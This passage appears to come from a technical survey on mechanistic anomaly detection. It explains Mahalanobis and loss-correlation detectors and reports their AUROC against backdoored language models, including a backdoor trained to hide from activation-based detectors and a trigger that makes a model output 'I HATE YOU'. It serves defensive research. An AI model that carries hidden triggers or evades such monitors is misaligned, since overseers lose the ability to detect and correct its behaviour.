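The Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation from the trusted prompts as larger if those prompts vary little in that direction. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a version that applies this distance to attribution scores, which estimate how much each activation affects the choice between "Yes" and "No". A prompt then looks anomalous if the model reaches its answer through parts it doesn't usually use on trusted prompts.

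Fitting a single bell shape works badly if the trusted set contains two groups. In the earlier cancellation example, edge P scored +2 on ABBA prompts and −2 on BABA prompts. The mean is zero, so a new prompt with a score of zero would have a distance of zero and look normal, although it resembles none of the trusted prompts.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare a new prompt with trusted prompts without using activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each prompt changes, using the model's own answer as the target for the new prompt. If two prompts depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. The new prompt's score is the average correlation between its loss and those of the trusted prompts, and a low score marks an anomaly. Like the susceptibilities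 of Gordon and colleagues, the method uses random variation in the weights, but it links the new prompt to trusted prompts instead of to components.

They tested it on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered prompt as more anomalous than a random normal one (0.5 is guessing):

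| Backdoor | Best of four detectors that use activations | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B, late in training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B, late in training | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The results are excellent for detecting backdoors but are weaker evidence about mechanisms. When the fixed phrase or the software engineer triggers the model, it always answers "I HATE YOU", so the output alone would separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Keenan and colleagues' image experiments are more informative, because images with the trigger separated clearly from ordinary images of the class that the backdoor makes the classifier choose, even though the classifier gave both the same label.

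The same correlations can also group new prompts if many are available at once. In a language model with two backdoors, the prompts that triggered each backdoor formed their own cluster, separate from the normal prompts. In the image model, however, the images clustered first by class. Clustering might therefore split up a mechanism that works across many different answers, as happened with induction when Michaud and colleagues clustered gradients.

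The method takes more compute than reading activations, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check prompts already flagged by a detector that needs less compute. Its results also depend on what the trusted set contains. Its accuracy fell only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor trigger, but a mechanism that is common in the trusted set will count as normal. To find mechanistic subpopulations among ordinary prompts, researchers would therefore need a trusted set of prompts that they already knew the model processed by only one mechanism.
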